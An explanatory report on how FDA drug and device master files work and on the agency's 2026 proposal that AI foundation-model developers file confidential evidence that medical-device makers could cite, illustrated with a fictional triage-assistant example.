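# Drug and device master files as a model for confidential AI safety filings

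## What a master file is and why it has been proposed for AI

A master file is a confidential submission from a supplier to a regulator. With the supplier's permission, customers may cite the file in their own applications, but they may not read it. Drug suppliers have used such files for decades, and device suppliers have their own version. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked whether companies that train AI models could file in the same way.

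A drug company that sells a medicine in capsules often buys the empty gelatin shells from a specialist firm, which may not want the company to know exactly what goes into them or how it makes them. The FDA still needs to know, because patients swallow the shell along with the drug. Brigid Bondoc, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, used the capsule as a comparison when the trade news site MedTech Dive asked about the FDA's AI idea.

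Even a simple capsule shell needs a regulator's attention, because it can affect how a drug is delivered. Capsugel's *Reduced Risk and Faster Time to Market with Sigma Quality Hard Capsules* (2017), a sales brochure from a large capsule maker, explains that variation in shell weight can change how the capsule breaks up and dissolves. In an inhaler, where each capsule holds very little powder, it can also change how much drug the patient gets. The drug company can check some of this by weighing and measuring the shells that arrive, but it tests only a small sample. Capsugel typically makes 10 to 20 million capsules in a lot, and the standard sampling tables ask for at most 2,000 of them. The company puts its defect rate at no more than 3.4 per million. At that rate, a lot of 20 million could contain 68 defective capsules, and a sample of 2,000 would miss all of them more than 99% of the time.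 To address printing defects, Capsugel re-engineered its presses and inspected every capsule electronically. The supplier knows these details of its process, but a customer could not discover them by examining the shells.

A master file lets a supplier send this knowledge directly to the regulator instead of through the customer. The capsule maker sends the FDA a written account of the composition, the manufacturing process and its test results. It then gives the drug company a letter of authorization, which permits the FDA to consult the file in support of that company's application. The drug company includes the letter in its application, which the FDA's reviewers read alongside the file. Capsugel reported that it had submitted master files for all its products and that customers could obtain such letters. The supplier that submits and maintains the file is called the holder, and the company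 that seeks approval for the finished product is called the applicant, though for devices the FDA often says "sponsor".

The FDA's *Device Master Files*, a guide for industry, gives two reasons for the system. One is to protect suppliers' trade secrets while still allowing a sound scientific evaluation of the device. The other is to let a single file serve several products that rely on the same material or process, such as one method of sterilization. The system is meant for suppliers with a secret to protect. In its draft guidance *Drug Master Files* (2019), the FDA observes that suppliers do not typically file for nonproprietary materials. A capsule maker that uses a textbook recipe, for example, could share the recipe without a master file.

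### The same problem with an AI model

Many AI products also have a bought-in component at their centre. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which other companies build products. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that companies can adapt such models to health care tasks for which nobody originally developed them. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are familiar examples. The developer is the company that trains the foundation model. The deployer is the company that builds or offers a product using someone else's model, and that answers for the product's safety. (Usage varies here. The European Union's AI Act calls many of these companies "downstream providers" and keeps "deployer" for those who use a system.)

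A deployer in a field where mistakes injure people has to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The claim "this model is safe" is too broad to be a safety case because it doesn't specify who is using the model or for what. Medical regulators seldom use the phrase "safety case", but an application to market a device serves much the same purpose.

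The developer holds some of the evidence the deployer needs. According to Hall Render, a device maker may be unable to see how the developer trained and evaluated the model, or the model's architecture, limitations and updates. The developer may regard much of this as a trade secret and may see little to gain from sharing it. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, quotes the agency's phrase for this, "limited incentive to disclose".

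More testing by the deployer would help, but a chatbot is harder to sample than a batch of capsules. The capsules are countable and nearly identical, while a chatbot accepts anything a person might type and can answer the same question differently from one time to the next. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the FDA's concern that nobody could practically test a representative sample of everything such a device might receive and produce.

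The FDA has suggested using master files for AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no policy but asks for comment on a foundation model master file. The model's developer would submit the file in confidence, and device makers could cite it with the developer's permission. The developer would be the file's holder, and the device maker would be the applicant.

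The comparison is loose in at least two respects. A capsule shell carries the drug and then dissolves, whereas a foundation model produces most of what the user of an AI product sees. Capsules also vary little between batches. Capsugel measured 42 batches of one size over two years and found average weights between 73.4 and 76.7 milligrams, against a target of 76. It tells customers that they will see no difference in a batch bought six months later. Customers can't count on that consistency with a model that runs on the developer's computers. In 2024 Innolitics proposed to the FDA that a device maker rerun its performance test every night, in case the supplier had changed the model without saying so.

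### An invented example: the hospital triage assistant

Suppose a company, Fernhill, sells hospitals a symptom-triage assistant. A patient describes what is wrong, and the assistant asks follow-up questions, then advises the patient to go to the emergency department now, book an appointment, or stay home and watch for certain signs. Fernhill pays a much larger company, Oxbow, for access to its model rather than training its own. Fernhill adds instructions, a library of hospital protocols for the model to consult, and filters on what the assistant may say. Both companies are fictional. Fernhill is the deployer, and would be the applicant if it sought FDA authorization. Oxbow is the developer, and would be the holder if it filed a master file.

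The assistant can under-escalate, such as by telling someone with a heart attack to rest, or over-escalate by sending people to hospital who don't need to go. According to Hall Render, the FDA links over-escalation to unnecessary care, strained resources, anxious patients and, over time, less trust in the tool. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper places advice about whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain high on its risk scale, even though the output is "just information".

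The FDA has authorized few generative AI devices, if any. After the discussion paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none that used generative AI. Innolitics disagrees, citing a product from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says this product puts a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may only be about what qualifies as a generative AI device.

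Fernhill can find out a good deal without Oxbow's help. Innolitics summarizes ten kinds of test that the FDA's paper proposes for the finished device, and most of them require only access to the model from the developer. Fernhill can write several thousand fictional patients and record how quickly the assistant recognizes the dangerous cases, including those whose symptoms emerge slowly over a conversation. It can reword a complaint or reorder the details and see whether the advice changes. It can also try dialects and low levels of literacy, check whether the assistant admits uncertainty, and hire people to try to talk it out of its role. It can then test in conditions closer to real care, by having actors play patients or by running a shadow deployment, in which the assistant gives advice on real cases, staff never see that advice, and clinicians later compare it with what they would have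 recommended.

Other things only Oxbow knows:

- What was in the training data. If the medical questions that Fernhill uses as a test were already in there, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Innolitics reports that the FDA names this problem, contamination, as a weakness of public test sets. Fernhill can write fresh questions, but it still won't know which patients or which outdated guidelines the data over-represent.
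- The results of Oxbow's internal evaluations, among them any health tests on which the model did badly and which Oxbow never published.
- Known failures. Oxbow's engineers may have noticed, say, that the model loses track of early details in long conversations. For Fernhill that could mean a patient who mentions blood thinners in the first message and a blow to the head in the twentieth.
- Planned updates. Hall Render points out that the underlying model can influence what a product refuses to discuss. If Oxbow's next version is more reluctant to talk about overdoses, the assistant may have nothing useful to tell a patient who has just taken one.

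Fernhill could fill some of these gaps through testing more easily than others. With enough money and some luck, it might rediscover the problem with long conversations by itself, and Oxbow's knowledge would mainly save time by showing it where to look. Tests can expose the effects of the training data, but can seldom trace those effects to the data. Testing cannot reveal next month's update, because the updated model does not exist yet or is not available to Fernhill.

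The hospital and its doctors are one step further away. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how these devices perform, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. "Developers" in that title means the makers of the tools, which here is primarily Fernhill. Fernhill is better placed to evaluate its device than a doctor on a night shift, but it lacks some of what it would need to do so well.

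### Four views on what should happen to the developer's evidence

The FDA's request for comment closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs professionals, counts more than 500 responses with widely varying advice. There are four main views on the narrower question of who besides Oxbow should read its evidence.

- Voluntary filing, the idea that the FDA has put out for comment, would let Oxbow submit its evidence to the regulator if it chose to, and let Fernhill cite the file unseen.
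- Compulsory filing with advance assessment, which attracts people who doubt that developers will volunteer, would oblige Oxbow to file and have the regulator assess the file before any customer's application depended on it.
- Disclosure to deployers would put the evidence in Fernhill's own hands, since Fernhill has to make the safety case, and lawyers for device makers already favour a contractual form of it: Hall Render advises companies to review their rights to transparency, audits and notice of updates.
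- Judging only the finished product would mean testing the assistant as patients meet it and leaving Oxbow's files out of the matter, a position close to that of the business federation behind the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which wants evaluation to focus on demonstrated performance under defined conditions of use.

These positions overlap more than the list suggests. The FDA holds the first view and part of the last. Eglovitch quotes its paper as saying that the agency would evaluate the final device "and not the foundation model standing alone", and the law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), interprets the paper as leaving that evaluation to the device manufacturer. On this reading, a master file would supplement Fernhill's tests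 without replacing any of them. The Chamber represents both device manufacturers and foundation model providers, so its members include companies in both Fernhill's and Oxbow's positions.

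## How drug and device master files work

The FDA has suggested a device master file for AI models. It has written much more about drug master files, though, so they show more clearly who submits what, who reads it and who is told about problems. The drug rules begin with a short federal regulation, 21 CFR 314.420. Filing is voluntary, and a supplier may cite its file in its own applications as well as let customers cite it in theirs.

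### A drug file from submission to decision

*Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026), by a supervisor in the FDA's drug centre, explains these letters through an invented example. A supplier called API by Scotty makes dilithium crystals, a fictional material from *Star Trek*, and sells them to a generic drug company called Drugs Are Us. ("API" stands for active pharmaceutical ingredient, the part of a medicine that produces its effect.) Scotty is the holder and Drugs Are Us is the applicant. Johnson uses the example only to explain letters of authorization, but it works just as well for the rest of a file's life.

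Scotty first asks for a file number, which the FDA now assigns before an electronic submission arrives. It then sends in the technical material. For an active ingredient, the FDA's *Guideline for Drug Master Files* (1989) asks for a summary of every significant step in the manufacturing process and the controls on it. Scotty also signs a statement that the file is current and that it will do what the file describes. (The FDA's 2019 revision retains most of the older text and was still a draft in March 2026.)

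FDA staff check the submission for format and missing pieces. The filer then receives either a letter listing problems with the filing or an acknowledgement (Skoda 2025, *Cross-comparison to Other Drug Master Files and Lessons Learned*). The FDA does not judge the science until an application cites the file.

Scotty writes a letter of authorization (LOA) to let Drugs Are Us cite the master file. The template in the FDA's *Letter of Authorization* allows the named customer to incorporate specified information into its applications and allows the FDA to review that information when it considers them. Each customer needs its own letter. Scotty sends the letter to the FDA for the master file, and Drugs Are Us puts a copy in its application. Johnson summarizes the rule as "No LOA = No Review", and it applies even when the holder and the applicant are the same company. The master file must also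 list every company that may cite it and what each may cite.

An applicant can cite all of a file or part of it. Skoda gives the example of a file that covers many flavourings, of which an applicant may need only one. Unless the letter specifies a part, the FDA assumes that the applicant is using everything in the file. In Johnson's example, Scotty adds a second factory that the FDA has never inspected. Drugs Are Us buys only from the first factory, but its letter doesn't specify this, and the FDA declines to approve its application because of the second. Scotty then amends the letter to name the first factory, and the FDA approves the application.

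An AI developer that described several models in one file could have the same problem. Under drug practice, a fault in a version that Fernhill didn't use might delay the triage assistant unless Oxbow's letter specified the version Fernhill did use.

Once Drugs Are Us has submitted its application with the letter, FDA reviewers read the relevant part of Scotty's file and decide whether it is adequate to support that application. The FDA never approves or disapproves the file itself, a point printed in capital letters in the 1989 guideline. A single file can support several applications, and each finding applies to only one of them. This is reasonable for drugs, because reviewers might accept a level of some impurity in a skin cream that would be too high in an injection. It also means that Scotty can't say the FDA has approved its crystals. Likewise, Oxbow would not receive a general certificate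 that its model was safe.

### Who learns what when reviewers find a fault

Suppose the reviewers decide that Scotty hasn't shown that its crystals survive storage in a warm warehouse. Under the 1989 guideline, the FDA writes to Scotty with the details. At the same time, it tells Drugs Are Us that the file needs more information and identifies the general subject of the problem. But "details of the deficiency are disclosed only to the DMF [drug master file] holder", so Drugs Are Us might learn that the problem concerns stability, but not which test Scotty failed or how badly.

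Scotty answers by amending the file. It should also send Drugs Are Us a copy of the amendment's cover letter, so that the customer knows Scotty has answered. The customer won't learn much else from the letter, which need only describe the amendment's purpose in a phrase such as "revised process".

Skoda's more recent list of what the FDA can share with an applicant is narrower. It includes only public information and the status of the file, such as adequate or inadequate, and it excludes confidential review information. It doesn't mention the general subject of a fault. That may only be because slides are brief, but it leaves some doubt about how much an applicant can count on hearing today.

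The holder also has limited information. The FDA can discuss Scotty's file with Scotty, but it can't share technical information from the Drugs Are Us application or the agency's target date for deciding on it. Scotty may not know how urgently its customer needs an answer unless the customer tells it.

These limits bind the FDA, but Scotty can still show Drugs Are Us the whole letter, so a customer with bargaining power can try to secure that in its contract. Fernhill would have good reason to do so. If reviewers thought Oxbow's evidence on long conversations was too thin, the FDA might tell Fernhill only that the file needed more information on performance testing. Fernhill's product would then be delayed, and Fernhill couldn't learn from the FDA whether to add a safeguard, narrow the product's use or look for another model.

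### Keeping a drug file current

Scotty's duties continue after the FDA approves the customer's drug. Under the regulation, if Scotty adds, changes or deletes anything in the file, it must notify in writing each company that has permission to cite the affected information. The FDA asks holders to give this notice well before they make the change, so that customers have time to amend their applications. The regulation doesn't specify how much the notice must reveal. In the FDA's template letter, the holder promises to report that it has changed the file but doesn't promise to explain the change.

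Once a year, the holder should send the FDA a report of everything that has changed, along with an updated list of the companies that may cite the file and any whose permission it withdrew during the year. If nothing has changed, the holder should confirm that. A holder that doesn't report can delay the applications that depend on its file, and the FDA can eventually close the file. If Scotty sells its crystal business, it notifies the FDA and its customers, and the buyer formally accepts the file.

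### File types, fees and early checks

The FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)* lists four types, numbered II to V. The agency's rule *New Drug Applications; Drug Master Files* (2000) removed Type I, which was for descriptions of factories and their staff.

- Type II covers active ingredients, the intermediate substances and materials that go into making them, and finished drug products.
- Type III covers packaging.
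- Type IV covers inactive ingredients, such as colourings and flavourings.
- Type V covers other reference information that the FDA agrees to accept.

New kinds of evidence tend to go into Type V files. The holder must first write to the FDA to explain what it wants to file, and in 1989 the agency discouraged companies from using Type V for miscellaneous material. The FDA has since found several uses for it. The agency's 2019 notice of draft guidance, *Type V Drug Master Files*, concerns products that combine a drug with a device containing electronics or software. Suppliers can now also file computer simulation models under Type V.

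The FDA makes an exception for biologics, which include vaccines and antibodies. It generally expects a biologic's licence holder to know and control how the product is made, and as a scientific matter it has generally not let applicants cite somebody else's master file for the biological substance itself. This precedent is awkward for AI because a foundation model is closer to a product's active substance than to its capsule, and its behaviour depends heavily on how the developer trained it. A sceptic could argue that Fernhill, like a vaccine maker, ought to know how the model was trained.

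Most drug master files are free to submit. According to the FDA's *Generic Drug User Fee Amendments*, only Type II files for active ingredients in generic drugs incur a fee. The holder pays once, when a generic application first cites the file or when the holder requests a completeness assessment, whichever comes first. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists the fee for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, as $109,899. That is 7.1% more than the fiscal 2026 fee of $102,584.

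The fee doesn't depend on how much work a particular file causes. The FDA's *Generic Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows how the agency calculated the fee for fiscal 2026. By law, master files must bring in 5% of the generic drug programme's fee revenue. The FDA divided that share, about $33.5 million, by the 327 fee-paying files it expected that year. The applicant may pay on the holder's behalf, and if nobody pays, the FDA will not accept an application that cites the file. An applicant can't avoid the fee by describing the ingredient's manufacture in its own application, because it then owes an equivalent fee unless someone has already paid for that ingredient from that factory.

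In a completeness assessment, the FDA checks a file against a series of questions. The file must pass before the FDA will add it to a public list of files available for reference. Scotty can pay the fee and request the assessment before it has any customers. Passing would give prospective customers some reassurance, but not much, because the FDA warns that the assessment does not replace the full scientific review.

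In a few cases, the FDA can also begin its scientific review of certain Type II files six months before a customer submits certain generic applications or requests to change an approved drug (FDA, 2024). The holder must request this early review and show that its file meets the criteria, and the FDA can deny the request. A customer must still be planning a particular application, whereas in Europe a supplier of an active ingredient can obtain a certificate before any customer has applied.

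Outsiders can find out that a drug master file exists. Skoda notes that the FDA publishes a quarterly list of active files, and an older FDA page shows that the list gives each file's type, status, holder and subject. A competitor could learn from the list that a company had filed on a particular substance, but not how the company makes it.

### How device files differ

The device regulations define a master file in two sentences, as a reference source that may contain details of a facility, process, methodology or component used in making a device. The working rules come mainly from the FDA's guide for device companies, and they are looser than the drug rules.

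The guide prescribes no particular content, but the submission must be substantive and must contain information that someone could reasonably regard as a trade secret or as confidential commercial or financial information. Oxbow couldn't open a file with a marketing summary, or with only test scores that it had already published. The guide's list of what device files may hold includes clinical and nonclinical study data alongside materials, subassemblies, packaging and sterilization, so the results of Oxbow's internal evaluations would probably fit.

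The same latitude would allow Oxbow to be selective, since the guide does not require a holder to include unfavourable tests. But the FDA warns that an incomplete or inaccurate file may harm the client's application, and its staff may inspect the holder's operations while they evaluate that application. Under the eCFR's rules for premarket approval, the FDA's route for many of the highest-risk devices, a cited file is treated as part of the application, and a misleading silence or omission may be a false statement of material fact. A developer that filed its good health evaluations and left out a bad one would be taking a legal risk, though it might argue that the missing test had no bearing on the client's product.

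The holder of a device master file gives the letter of authorization to the client, who puts it in the submission. Unlike with drugs, the FDA asks holders not to send the letter to the agency directly. The holder can restrict the letter to a named device or add further limits.

Once the FDA has consulted the file and approved the client's product, the holder can't withdraw its authorization. This protects a device maker from a supplier that changes its mind or wants to renegotiate. If Oxbow decided to sell a rival product, for instance, Fernhill would not lose the regulatory support for its assistant. The protection covers only the evidence, so Oxbow could still retire the model itself, leaving Fernhill with an approved device that it could no longer run.

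The device guide stresses the timing of a change notice more than the drug regulation does. Holders must tell clients before they make a proposed change to the product or how they make it. Otherwise, the FDA reasons, the client might sell a device that differs from the one the agency approved, with consequences for the client's legal liability. Under the drug guideline, the FDA gives the holder the details of a fault and tells the applicant only the general subject. The device guide has no equivalent rule, so if the FDA used a device file for AI, it would need to decide what to tell Fernhill about a fault.

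That question already arises for master files that support applications to more than one of the FDA's product centres. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA guidance outlines where to send "cross-center" master files*, reports on draft guidance about where companies should submit these files. A foundation model's file could easily become one of them if one company built a medical device on the model and another used it in developing a drug. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Combo products, drug industry groups seek more clarity*, reports that trade groups have asked the FDA how it will deal with deficiencies in such files and how its centres will communicate with applicants.

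### The existing invitation to software vendors

The FDA has already asked makers of general-purpose software to submit master files. Its guidance covers off-the-shelf software, meaning a generally available component over which the device maker lacks complete life-cycle control. The vendor decides how to build the software, when to update it and when to stop supporting it. A typical example is the copy of Windows on the machine a doctor uses to adjust a patient's pacemaker. Oxbow's model also appears to meet the definition.

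If vendors didn't want to show device makers how they had developed and validated their software, FDA (1999) invited them to put those details in a device master file. The FDA reissued the guidance in 2019 and 2023, and the 2023 version, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices*, repeats the invitation almost word for word.

The 1999 version had more advice for vendors on what to write. Under that version, a file should cover the software's development, validation and known bugs. The vendor should match the level of detail to the risk of the devices likely to use the software, and should consider which uses were suitable or unsuitable. The master-file passage in the 2023 version omits this advice, although much of it would suit a foundation model. Fernhill lacks a list of known bugs, but it couldn't read one in a master file. It would see a warning about unsuitable uses only if Oxbow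 also published the warning or passed it on.

The 1999 guidance discusses a commercially available neural network, a type of AI program that learns to recognize patterns from examples. A company that built the network into a device for screening Pap smears, which detect early signs of cervical cancer, would need to validate it extensively. A company that used the same network for a less critical analysis of brain waves might need less rigorous documentation. As with drug files, the evidence the FDA wanted about a component depended on the product it was used in.

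The FDA says a device manufacturer that uses off-the-shelf software gives up control of the software's life cycle "but still bears the responsibility" for the device's continued safety and effectiveness. For biologics, by contrast, the agency generally expects the licence holder to have control as well as responsibility.

For devices whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA also wants the device maker to show that the vendor's development methods are good enough for the intended use, perhaps by reviewing them. The maker should also show that it could cope if the vendor changed the software or stopped supporting it. If the maker can't show that the vendor's methods are good enough, and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the FDA says the software may not be appropriate for the device. A master file could supply some of the missing evidence about those methods, but only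 if the vendor agreed to submit one.

The 2023 guidance gives no count of the vendors that have agreed to file, and the fact that the passage was kept through two reissues doesn't show that anyone has used it. Frequent filing would be encouraging for AI, because these vendors are in much the same position as Oxbow, with a general-purpose product for which medical devices may be a small market. If very few have filed, that would suggest that an invitation alone does little.

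### What public-records law protects

The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request records from federal agencies. A file that a supplier sends to the FDA in confidence is still a government record, so a competitor, a journalist or an injured patient's lawyer might request it. The FDA can withhold whatever it determines to be a trade secret or confidential commercial or financial information. It advises holders of device files to mark the passages they consider confidential, but the agency decides what qualifies. Anything the holder has already made public, such as a product specification sheet, is not protected.

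Under section 314.420, the same disclosure rules apply to a company with permission to cite a drug master file as to the public. A letter of authorization therefore gives Drugs Are Us no right to see the file it cites.

The rules for devices are most detailed for products that go through premarket approval. A master file that the applicant cites becomes part of the application's record, and the eCFR sets out when the public can see it. The FDA generally doesn't disclose the data before it makes a decision. After it approves or refuses the device, it releases a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind the decision, including any that came from a supplier's master file. A rival can't use the summary as evidence for its own device.

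The FDA protects manufacturing methods and quantitative formulas more strongly than unpublished safety and effectiveness data. It releases methods and formulas only if they are already public, or if the applicant has abandoned the device and they are no longer secret. It can release safety and effectiveness data in more situations, such as when the applicant abandons the application, or when the FDA refuses it and the applicant has exhausted its appeals. Even then, the FDA withholds data that still qualify as trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

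If Fernhill took this route, Oxbow's training methods would probably be safer from disclosure than its evaluation results. That assumes the FDA would treat training as a kind of manufacturing, which the regulation doesn't settle. Oxbow's exposure would also depend partly on events outside its control, because if Fernhill's application failed for unrelated reasons, Oxbow could have to defend the secrecy of the evaluations it had filed in confidence against a public request.

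### Drug and device rules side by side

| | Drug master files | Device master files |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | 21 CFR 314.420 and FDA guidance | Definition and disclosure rules in 21 CFR part 814, and the FDA's guide |
| Content | Four types, with guidance on each | No fixed content, but the file must be substantive and include confidential information |
| Letter of authorization | Holder sends it to the FDA and the applicant | Holder gives it to the client, who submits it |
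| Use in review | FDA finds the file adequate or inadequate for one application and never approves the file | FDA consults the file when it evaluates the client's submission |
| Notice of a fault | Holder gets the details; applicant gets the general subject | No stated division |
| Change notice | In writing, and preferably well before the change | Before the change |
| Withdrawing authorization | Holder reports withdrawals in its annual list | Impossible once the FDA has approved the client's product |
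| Fee | $109,899 in fiscal 2027, once, for active ingredients in generic drugs | None in RAPS's list of device fees |
| Public information | Quarterly list of files; trade secrets stay closed | Summary of safety and effectiveness data after a premarket approval decision; trade secrets stay closed |

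## The case for voluntary filing by AI model developers

The FDA invites software vendors to submit master files, but the invitation gives little guidance on what to include. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the agency applied the idea of master files to foundation models and suggested a list of contents.

### What the FDA put out for comment

Master files take up a small part of the paper. According to Innolitics, the paper has 30 pages and 26 numbered questions, and the master file idea appears in the seventh section, with the suggested contents in a footnote. Foundation model developers and "platform providers" could both file, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter. "Platform providers" probably means cloud companies that rent out access to other firms' models.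 If Fernhill reached Oxbow's model through one of these companies, that company might add filters and keep logs that Oxbow didn't know about.

Innolitics says developers would submit model card or system card information. A model card describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail. A system card also covers the filters and tools around the model. Developers already publish many of these cards, so the most useful part of a confidential file would be what the public version leaves out.

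Hall Render and Innolitics both summarize the suggested contents. The examples on the right apply them to the fictional triage assistant.

| Suggested contents | What an FDA reviewer might learn about the model behind Fernhill's assistant |
|---|---|
| Model architecture | The model's basic design, including how long a conversation it can handle |
| Training data provenance | Where Oxbow got its text, and whether that text included well-known medical test questions |
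| Supported use cases | Whether Oxbow intends the model to advise patients at all |
| Known limitations and failure modes | That the model tends to lose early details in long conversations |
| Health care benchmark results | Scores on medical tests, including some that Oxbow never published |
| Subgroup performance | Whether the model does worse when patients write in a dialect or with limited literacy |
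| Safety guardrails | Which questions about overdoses Oxbow's own filters block |
| Update commitments | How much warning Oxbow promises before it replaces the model |
| Availability of audit logs | Whether Oxbow keeps records that could help explain a dangerous answer |

Most of this describes the model as it stands. The entries on updates and audit logs are closer to terms of service. Innolitics quotes the FDA's phrase for the update entry as "update notification commitments". Fernhill would want the same commitments in its contract, because it couldn't read them in the file.

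Hall Render's version of the list covers where the training data came from, but not the data themselves. It also leaves out the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. Under that version, a reviewer could read Oxbow's account of its data but could not search the data for Fernhill's test questions.

Fernhill would cite the file in its own application, with Oxbow's authorization, as device makers do now. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported. Fernhill would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective, and Hall Render says this includes the device's configuration, its intended users and the setting where they use it. In a passage Innolitics quotes from the paper, the FDA restates the principle that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

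The paper is only a request for comment, and the FDA states on its web page that the paper is "not intended to address whether the approaches discussed are within FDA's existing legal ...". Arnold & Porter therefore treats the need for new legislation as an open question. Lenz (2026), a device-regulation specialist, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the ideas about design and premarket review appear to fit existing processes, while those about monitoring devices after sale may need new authority. Voluntary master files are probably among the easier cases, since the FDA already runs a master file programme and no developer would have to join it.

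Covington estimates that a formal policy could take months or years. The firm draws a comparison with the FDA's earlier work on AI devices, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021. The main guidance documents followed years later. But the first predetermined change control plans, in which a device maker describes certain future changes for the FDA to authorize in advance, appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized them. A developer might set a precedent in the same way by submitting a device master file now.

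### Earlier versions of the idea

FDA staff had raised the possibility of a master file for software built on a language model at least two years before the discussion paper, in a meeting with the consultancy Innolitics. Innolitics was planning a product called Contrast Llama, which would determine whether a CT scan used a contrast agent (a substance that makes some tissues easier to see) and which part of the body the scan showed. The product would use Llama 2, a language model Meta had released for download, to interpret the scan's text labels, and a separate open-source program to analyse the images. Innolitics' *Foundation Models (LLM, LAM, LVM, LxM) and FDA Clearance* (2024) reproduces the FDA's written response and the meeting minutes.

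The written response illustrates the problem that a master file would address. The FDA asked Innolitics to describe the architecture and training of both models, including layers, loss functions (the formulas that score a model's errors during training), sampling methods and the mix of patients in the data. It noted that some of these details might apply only to the image program. Innolitics had trained neither model. It could download Llama 2 and freeze it, which FDA staff encouraged, but it couldn't tell from the weights which texts Meta had used for training.

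According to the minutes, the FDA suggested that Innolitics consider the master file "program" so that other manufacturers could use Contrast Llama as a "component" of their own devices. Innolitics would have held the file for its software, which contained a foundation model, and Meta would have had no part in it. The suggestion shows that FDA staff saw master files as a way for device makers to share AI components, but not that they had thought of asking a foundation model's developer to file.

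Lawyers at Covington came closer to that in July 2025, although they were writing about drugs. Under the FDA's draft guidance on AI in the drug life cycle, a drug company that uses AI may have to give the agency detailed documentation of the model. The documentation might cover the training and testing data and the model's measured performance, and the FDA had not ruled out asking for the data themselves. But drug companies very often use a model that another firm developed, and that firm may be unable or unwilling to give them enough access to write the documentation. Covington observed that drug master files already solve this problem for other kinds of proprietary information, and suggested that AI developers could use them too.

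The lawyers had a recent precedent in a January 2025 FDA notice about using Type V drug master files for computer models in generic drug applications. Covington found some overlap between those models and the AI tools in the draft guidance, such as models that predict how a drug moves through the body. It also acknowledged that the notice never uses the term "artificial intelligence", and that it knew of no public statement from the FDA about models outside generic drug development. A developer that asked to open a Type V file would also have to explain why the information couldn't go in an ordinary application. The precedent is a fairly good legal analogy. The 2026 paper provides the evidence of explicit FDA interest that Covington lacked, but only for devices.

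### What voluntary filing could achieve

Voluntary filing appeals to Oxbow mainly because it keeps information secret. Fernhill can't rely on developers to publish that information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of how much AI companies disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Even without a real decline, a device maker would struggle to learn about training data from public documents.

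Oxbow could instead show its evidence to each customer under a confidentiality agreement, but more companies would then learn its secrets as its sales grew, and some of them might also work with Oxbow's competitors. Oxbow would show a master file only to the FDA, however many customers cited it. There is also a safety reason to keep some of the contents secret, since a detailed account of how people had got around the model's guardrails would help a reviewer but also anyone who wanted to get around them again.

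A single file could also save work. Hall Render expects fewer duplicate submissions when several device makers use the same model. Suppose Oxbow needs 2,000 hours to prepare a file and another 10 for each customer that wants to cite it, while answering one customer's questions individually takes 200 hours. With *n* customers, the file takes less work when 2,000 + 10*n* is less than 200*n*, which requires at least 11 customers. These invented figures somewhat overstate the file's advantage, because Oxbow could reuse its old answers and would have to keep the file current. But the saving would still depend on the number of customers, and a developer with only three medical customers might reasonably prefer to answer their questions individually.

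Besides saving time, device makers would no longer have to reproduce information they may not possess, a benefit that the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR) points out in *FDA Introduces a Potential Review Architecture for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Fernhill couldn't answer the FDA's questions about training data however long it spent on them. A letter from Oxbow would let it submit an application that it otherwise couldn't complete.

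WSGR also expects reviewers to benefit from having one consistent body of information about a model. Suppose Fernhill and two competitors all use Oxbow's model. Without a file, one might describe the model from its public card, another from conversations with Oxbow's sales staff, and the third from its own experiments, so FDA reviewers could easily get three different pictures of it. With a file, they would all start from the same account, and a reviewer who spotted a gap could warn colleagues handling the other applications. Reviewers might still reach different conclusions, and sometimes they should, because a weakness that is tolerable in a tool for specialists might be dangerous in one for patients.

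The letters of authorization would also help the FDA trace faults, a use the law firms don't discuss. Each application that relied on Oxbow's file would contain a letter, so the FDA would have a record of devices that used the model. If Oxbow or a hospital later discovered a serious fault, the agency could use that record to contact the device makers. The record would omit any device whose maker used the model without citing the file.

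Finally, a master file offers developers a limited role in medical regulation. A company that markets a medical device normally has to maintain a regulated quality system and report certain injuries and malfunctions. Oxbow may not want those obligations for what could be a small part of its business. According to Hall Render, one of the proposal's most notable features is that a developer could take part more directly without becoming the sponsor of a device.

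The argument for keeping the system voluntary is also strongest here. Oxbow doesn't need Fernhill's business, and it can forbid medical uses in its terms of service. If Oxbow had to file in order to serve medical customers, it might stop serving them, and Fernhill would have to build its assistant on another developer's model, possibly a worse one. Nobody has tested how many developers would leave. The possibility gives regulators a reason to start with voluntary filing, but it doesn't show that developers would file. The FDA has asked what would make a voluntary file useful when developers have little incentive to disclose.

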